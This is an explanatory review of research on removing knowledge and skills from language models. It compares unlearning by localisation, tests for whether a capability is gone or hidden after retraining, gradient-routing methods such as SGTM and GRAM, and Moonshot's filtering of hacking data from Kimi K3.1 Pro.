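They mainly compared two kinds of *localisation*, the search for the components responsible for something. *Output tracing* selects the components that most affect the final answer. They did this with attribution patching and *causal tracing*, a form of denoising. *Fact lookup* localisation selects the MLP blocks that add a fact about a person or thing to the residual stream. In the *extraction* stage, later components take the fact from the stream and turn it into an answer. As baselines, they trained random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model. Output tracing,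 fact lookup and the random selection each had the same number of trainable weights.

Finding the lookup stage took some manual work. For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activity after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLP blocks in those layers. For more varied facts, they first identified the components that act directly on the answer, then the MLP blocks that most influence the answer through those components.

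The sports data cover 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In some tasks, the researchers chose one sport and made the models either forget that its athletes play it or say that they play golf. In others, they made the models give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 individual athletes, or replaced 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false alternatives. In every task, they also trained the models to keep other facts and predict ordinary text.

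The table gives accuracy in per cent after training to forget who plays basketball.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
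| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching looks perfect on the original prompt, but the same model still picks basketball for 76.7 per cent of the players when the question lists four sports. Fact lookup reduces this to 11.0 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model may therefore have learned to avoid the answer "basketball" as well as, or instead of, losing the facts about the players. Training all MLP blocks or the whole model, which requires no search for the lookup stage, also did far better than output tracing.

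With the random selection, the model barely forgot anything, so its multiple-choice score can't be used to judge robustness. The random selection may also have been at a disadvantage, because in the editing tasks the researchers tuned the training settings for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for the random selection.

Fact lookup had its clearest advantage when the researchers changed individual athletes' sports. In multiple-choice questions, models edited this way gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited by any other method. When the researchers replaced a whole sport with golf, most of the methods did about equally well.

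Guo and colleagues think that output tracing does badly because it selects extraction components, which many facts share. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60 per cent of the weights in the extraction MLP blocks but only 9 per cent of those in the lookup blocks. Component C raised the same issue, but here the main problem was incomplete removal rather than collateral damage, because the fact stayed in the residual stream and the model could extract it in another way.

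The classifier results support this explanation. The classifiers could still identify an athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits based on output tracing, but did so much less often after fact lookup edits.

To test whether retraining would restore the original answers, the researchers trained each edited model on those answers for half of the athletes whose answers had been changed, then tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the answers after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after fact lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so a small recovery does not necessarily mean that any knowledge survived. The baselines, including random components, came close to fact lookup, so this test shows a clear difference only between fact lookup and output tracing.

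On the other tasks, the methods gave similar results after retraining. Every model recovered fully when a whole sport had been changed, because half of the players are enough to reveal the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no more than 7 per cent of the answers returned with any method.

### The dispute over localisation

Earlier work had cast doubt on the idea of editing a model where it stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then rewrote each fact at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. The tracing results explained 1.6 per cent, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent. Some layers were good places to edit wherever tracing placed the fact. Tracing was hardly more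 useful when the aim was to erase a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the stream.

This result might only mean that causal tracing identifies the wrong locations, as *Mechanistic Unlearning* would suggest. To rule that out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues controlled where the facts were stored in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). They taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, about fictional authors by training only a random tenth of the vectors through which MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Then they applied four unlearning methods, either to those vectors or to a different random tenth. Targeting the vectors that had been trained gave no reliable advantage in the trade-off between forgetting and retention, with every p-value above 0.3.

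In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known places, either the original weights of a 7-billion-parameter model or an added LoRA correction. Their method for locating the facts was almost always right, scoring 0.981 where guessing would give 0.5. Yet unlearning worked better in the place that held the fact for only 17 of 36 facts, while training the LoRA correction worked better for 35 of the 36. If each place held half of the facts, as the paired design suggests, editing each fact where it was stored would have to be the better choice about half the time. As in the work of Hase and colleagues, one place was easier to edit regardless of where the fact was.

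Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by what the planned update would do to them. For each group of weights $g$, they estimate the effects from gradients and calculate

$$s(g) = \frac{F_g - \max(R_g, P_g, 0)}{|N_g| + \epsilon},$$

where $F_g$ is the predicted gain in forgetting, $R_g$ and $P_g$ are the predicted harm to two kinds of behaviour worth keeping, $N_g$ is the predicted change on neutral text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A group with a gain of 10, harms of 2 and 4, and a neutral change of 2 would score about 3. This is close to ranking components by specificity, but it predicts the effect of training a component instead of measuring the effect of losing it.

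In a test on facts about invented authors, combining this score with a later revision of the selection beat random selection by only 0.005 and 0.007 under two unlearning objectives, measured as forgetting minus collateral damage. Random selection did better than seven of the nine other methods under both objectives, including several designed to find the right weights. A new method that outperforms only other published methods may therefore be no better than random selection.

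Location seems to matter more for how long the forgetting lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, confining the details of each of six groups to a separate 5 per cent of the weights. They measured how well each unlearning method's changes targeted the weights that held the details, with 0.5 representing chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515, while OracleGrad, which is given the location of the right weights, scored 0.915.

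They next trained the edited models on other people's details and repeatedly prompted the models for the forgotten details. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO, an ordinary method, was equally resistant to leaking phone and driving licence numbers. OracleGrad also has a different training objective from the methods it was compared with, so location may not explain its whole advantage.

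The kind of target may matter too. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained either a circuit, the whole model, or random components that matched the circuit in number and in their mix of attention and MLP parts.

| Target | Components trained | Accuracy on target (%) | Accuracy on task to be kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | Circuit | 26.4 | 45.7 |
| | Random | 28.4 | 44.1 |
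| | Whole model | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Copying repeated text | Circuit | 4.5 | 36.7 |
| | Random | 4.8 | 35.9 |
| | Whole model | 12.7 | 32.4 |

They conclude that localisation helps with knowledge, which depends mostly on MLP blocks, but not with skills such as copying, which depend more on attention. In their experiments, the important attention components changed considerably during training, so a circuit found beforehand was soon out of date. The figures only weakly support this contrast, because even for biology the circuit did only about two points better than random components. All three versions were also approaching the guessing level for the four-option biology questions, which left little room for a difference.

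All these studies edit models by training, and an edit in the wrong place can still succeed because training can make a component cancel information that comes from somewhere else. In contrast, ablating a component that plays no part in chemistry leaves the model's chemistry capability intact. Evidence that unlearning by training doesn't need localisation therefore doesn't show that a developer can ablate components at random. The success of OracleGrad also doesn't show that ablating the right components would remove a capability permanently.

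### Gone or only hidden

A model can fail every chemistry question and still contain most of what it needs to answer them. The capability is *hidden* if a new prompt or a little training brings it back, and *gone* if the model would have to relearn it from the beginning. If a few prompts don't bring it back, that is only weak evidence that it is gone.

The ideal comparison is with a model that never learned the target, so *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the material to be forgotten as its standard. Further training on harmless text that omits this material should not teach it to such a model, but often revives it in models that have undergone unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible reason. After a concept was erased, training on unrelated material moved the weights in almost exactly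 the opposite direction from the erasure.

For a broad capability, the speed of relearning is more informative than whether the model can relearn at all. If a model without any chemistry needs 10,000 examples to reach 60 per cent on a chemistry test, and the edited model needs 200, most of the capability must have survived. Training on half of the material and testing on the other half works for independent facts, but not for chemistry problems, because half of them can teach a model to solve the rest. Few developers can afford to train a large model again without chemistry, so most may have to make the comparison with smaller models.

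Slow recovery can also be a sign of general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports retraining 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been edited to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks. In two versions that had kept their general abilities, accuracy on that material rose by 27 and 30 percentage points. Versions that had collapsed recovered little because they could no longer do much of anything. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the similar point that a large random change to the weights can appear to resist retraining, so an edit should concentrate on weights that matter for the target and spare those that matter for other abilities.

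A model's accuracy before retraining also affects the comparison. Suppose retraining raises one model's accuracy on the target from 30 to 50 per cent and another's from 40 to 50. The first has recovered more points, but both end up equally capable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore takes versions that had forgotten the same amount before retraining and compares their final accuracy on questions held back from training.

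These tests are most useful in combination:

| Test | Capability gone | Capability hidden | Model collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phrasings of the target task | Fails | May succeed | Fails |
| Related skills and broad benchmarks | Close to normal | Close to normal | Very low |
| Brief retraining on the target | Slow recovery | Fast recovery | Usually little recovery |

If the capability returns quickly, the developer could repeat the ablation screen on the retrained model, because training can change which components support the capability. If the same components support it again, ablation left them able to relearn their old function. If different components now support it, the developer could remove those too, but would have to test again for general damage and for recovery after retraining.

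## Training models so that capabilities can be removed

Before training a new model, a developer can choose some components and then train the model so that the target capability ends up in them. Deleting those components should then remove the capability and leave the rest of the model intact, so the developer doesn't have to search for capability-specific components after training.

The idea comes from *gradient routing*. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every parameter, but gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on what the text is about. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried it on a model with 700 million parameters. They chose 20 tokens linked to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 dimensions of the MLP block in each of the first eight layers. Even after they retrained the model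 on virology text, removing these dimensions had raised its loss by 0.182 on text about dangerous biology, but only by 0.032 on educational web pages.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which they developed in a research programme run by Anthropic. Before training, they assigned a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer to the target capability. They then sorted the training text into three groups and treated each group differently.

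| Training text | Parameters that predict it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Only the designated ones |
| Labelled as other | All except the designated ones | All except the designated ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first rule prevents training on labelled target text from updating the rest of the model. The second trains the rest of the model to work without the designated parameters, so that it doesn't depend on them. After training, the developer sets the designated parameters to zero.

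The earlier method blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. The blocked gradients could not flow back to earlier layers, which distorted other updates. The method also still let target text change some weights outside the designated part. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the unwanted ones.

The unlabelled group matters most in practice, because no classifier finds all the target text. The model trains on the missed documents in the ordinary way, which could put the capability in any of its parameters, but most of what it learns from them goes to the designated ones. Cloud and colleagues called this *absorption*. Once labelled biology articles have trained the designated parameters, an unlabelled biology article activates them strongly and produces large updates there. The designated parameters probably also improve the model's predictions on the article, which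 leaves less error for the other parameters to correct.

Shilov and colleagues checked this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. When they switched off all the blocking and measured the updates, Spanish text mainly changed the designated parameters. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't be the whole explanation.

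To measure how much still escapes, they compared the model after deletion with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The *leakage* was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

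Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. With *data filtering*, which leaves labelled target text out of training, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Shilov and colleagues designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment.

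For any given loss on general topics, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. Its final loss on the neighbouring subjects lay between those of the two filtered models. It therefore kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from medicine and chemistry articles than the weakly filtered model did. It performed slightly worse on general topics, equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute.

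The researchers then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. For comparison, they included RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
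| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million biology tokens, and the SGTM model had to be trained on two thirds of that amount again to catch up. Some of the delay may come from its slightly weaker general abilities. When Shilov and colleagues retrained a weakly filtered model with the same general loss, it recovered at the same pace as the SGTM model in the later stages. SGTM still matched a model that had never been trained on the biology articles.

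### Separate modules for several capabilities

SGTM sets aside part of an ordinary network for one target. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several targets at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a small module to every MLP block for each specialised dataset, such as virology or cybersecurity. The output of the enlarged block is

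$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary MLP block, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the added modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is on and always learns. The shared parameters, which include all the attention heads, learn from that text only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Raising this proportion makes the model better at virology but isolates the capability less. On general text, the modules are mostly off, but a randomly chosen one is sometimes on, so that the model learns to work with or without them.

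Roland and colleagues measure performance by the *compute ratio*. A model's ratio for virology is 0.6 if it predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model, trained on all the data, did 60 per cent of the way through its training. The table gives ratios for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories with 48 topics, four of which had their own modules.

| Text | GRAM | Data filtering |
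|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Specialised topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One removed topic (stories about deadlines) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

A model that has never read a story about deadlines can still predict most of the words in one from its general knowledge of English, so the ratio can be as high as 0.61 even after the developer has removed the topic. The filtered model is the fairer standard, and GRAM did slightly better than it on this topic.

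In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had 49 million parameters. Deleting a module left the model about as weak in that subject as a filtered model, and nearly as good on general text as a model trained on everything. The extra loss fell mainly on a small number of specialised words, which is consistent with the module holding little besides knowledge of the subject. Because the experimenter knows what each module learned, such models could also help supply the reference sets that ablation screens lack.

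Filtering needs a separate training run for each combination of subjects, while one run with four GRAM modules gives 16 combinations. Virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with only one. GRAM also worked better with missing labels. When half of the training text was unlabeled, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method than GRAM, training a model on filtered text and then adding a LoRA correction for each specialised subject. When the labels were complete, deleting these corrections worked about as well as deleting GRAM modules, although using several corrections together made the model worse. GRAM may offer little advantage to a developer with good labels and only one subject to control.

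Roland and colleagues also tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other specialised subjects. The ratio for the removed subjects fell as the models grew. In an online summary, Roland and colleagues explain that larger models are still better at these subjects in absolute terms, but fall further behind a model of the same size trained on everything. Larger models were also more resistant to retraining. This is partly because every model was retrained on the same half a million tokens, far fewer than an attacker could use, and these were a smaller share of a larger model's original training data.

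### Memorised text

Both methods assume that ordinary training doesn't separate capabilities by itself. *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models* supports this assumption, reporting that memorised passages don't naturally become localised in particular neurons unless they are highly atypical.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared removing memorised stories from a model with removing memorised random strings. They trained one model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others that it saw 128 times each. For a second model, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the memorised text. The random strings were fairly easy to remove, but removing the natural stories did more damage to the model's general ability. A natural story follows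 the same grammar and plots as other stories, so the model can memorise it by slightly adjusting components it already uses. They prove, for a simplified network, that gradient descent favours this shared solution over a separate one.

Their first remedy let repeated stories change only one set of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and let all other text change only the rest. The model learned more slowly, because most of its neurons could not learn general lessons from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons also harmed the model, because they had stayed active throughout training and the other neurons had come to depend on them. SGTM and GRAM reduce this dependence by switching the special components off for much of the other text.

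The proposed alternative, *memorization sinks*, trains a large group of shared neurons on every passage. In small experiments, 70 per cent of the MLP neurons were shared and the rest formed a pool. Each passage had an identifying number that switched on the same 30 per cent of the pool every time the passage appeared. General knowledge builds up in the shared neurons because many passages reinforce it. The exact wording of one passage tends to fade there because other text overwrites it before the passage is repeated. The wording lasts longer in the pool neurons, which are off for most other text. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

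In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, without harming general performance. Much of the memorised text may remain, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could extract it. The method still worked when 10 per cent of repetitions had wrong identifying numbers, but not when half did. It targets exact wording, which is a narrower problem than removing a skill. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that labelling text by topic instead might extend the method to whole subjects.

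### Skills that depend on other skills

Some capabilities may be impossible to separate completely because a model can learn one only by building on another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial task. Each of four simple skills was to say whether a different group of four binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The compound skill was to do the same for all 16 digits together.

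When the researchers trained 40 small networks on the simple and compound tasks together, 27 learned the compound skill within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the compound task alone, none learned it, even though these networks saw five times as many compound examples for the same total number of examples. This is probably because a network first learns to answer for each group of four digits and then combines the four answers.

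If a dangerous skill combines simpler skills, a removable module can hold the final step but not the simpler skills, because other tasks need them too. Anyone who retrains the model to recover the dangerous skill would then start with most of what it requires. If a skill worth keeping builds on the target skill, removing the target will damage that dependent skill, and leaving the target out of training may prevent the model from learning the dependent skill.

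Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad range of text. A milder form of dependence appears in the Wikipedia experiment. The weak filter removed only biology articles, but the model's loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment was higher than without any filter.

### Leaving cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

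The Chinese company Moonshot tried data filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the model's weights. Moonshot tested how well three models could exploit real software flaws, and Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

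| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security-related text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. This eliminated fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the new training would otherwise have added.

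General programming skill is the most likely reason. Finding and exploiting a flaw involves reading code, running tools and correcting failed attempts, and Moonshot deliberately kept the training for these skills. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which the released model scored 67 per cent on a general programming test, up from 13 per cent for Kimi K3. Its score on a cybersecurity index rose from 41 to 64 per cent.

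However, the comparison probably understates what filtering can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot's goal was also limited. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

A cybersecurity module might not have been better for removing hacking ability. The module in the GRAM experiment learned from research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. Deleting the module would remove knowledge found mainly in those papers, but not the programming skill that also makes a model good at hacking.

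### The costs of planning ahead

The developer has to name the capability before training begins. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability only after training, no module will contain it, and the developer will have to search for it with ablations. The developer can add modules for many possible dangers, up to a point. In the experiment with children's stories, GRAM could still separate 20 topics, though the model performed slightly better on removed topics as the number of topics grew.

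A second difficulty is labelling the training text accurately. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for dangerous biology that finds 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Using it as a filter would discard over 8 per cent of the training text. Absorption makes missed documents less harmful, but the tests of GRAM removed labels at random, whereas real classifiers make systematic mistakes. If a classifier regularly missed virology in lecture transcripts, the module might never learn to absorb that kind of text.

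The GRAM experiments used models that had only learned to predict text, and nobody knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns them into assistants. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. A user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, such as by pasting in a virology paper. Filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM.

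These methods help an existing model only if its developers retrain it from scratch. As a possible compromise, Michaud and colleagues took one of their small trained networks and trained it further on the skill to be kept, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. Pruning could then remove an unrelated skill that had partly survived pruning before, but the network had only two small hidden layers and was much simpler than a language model.
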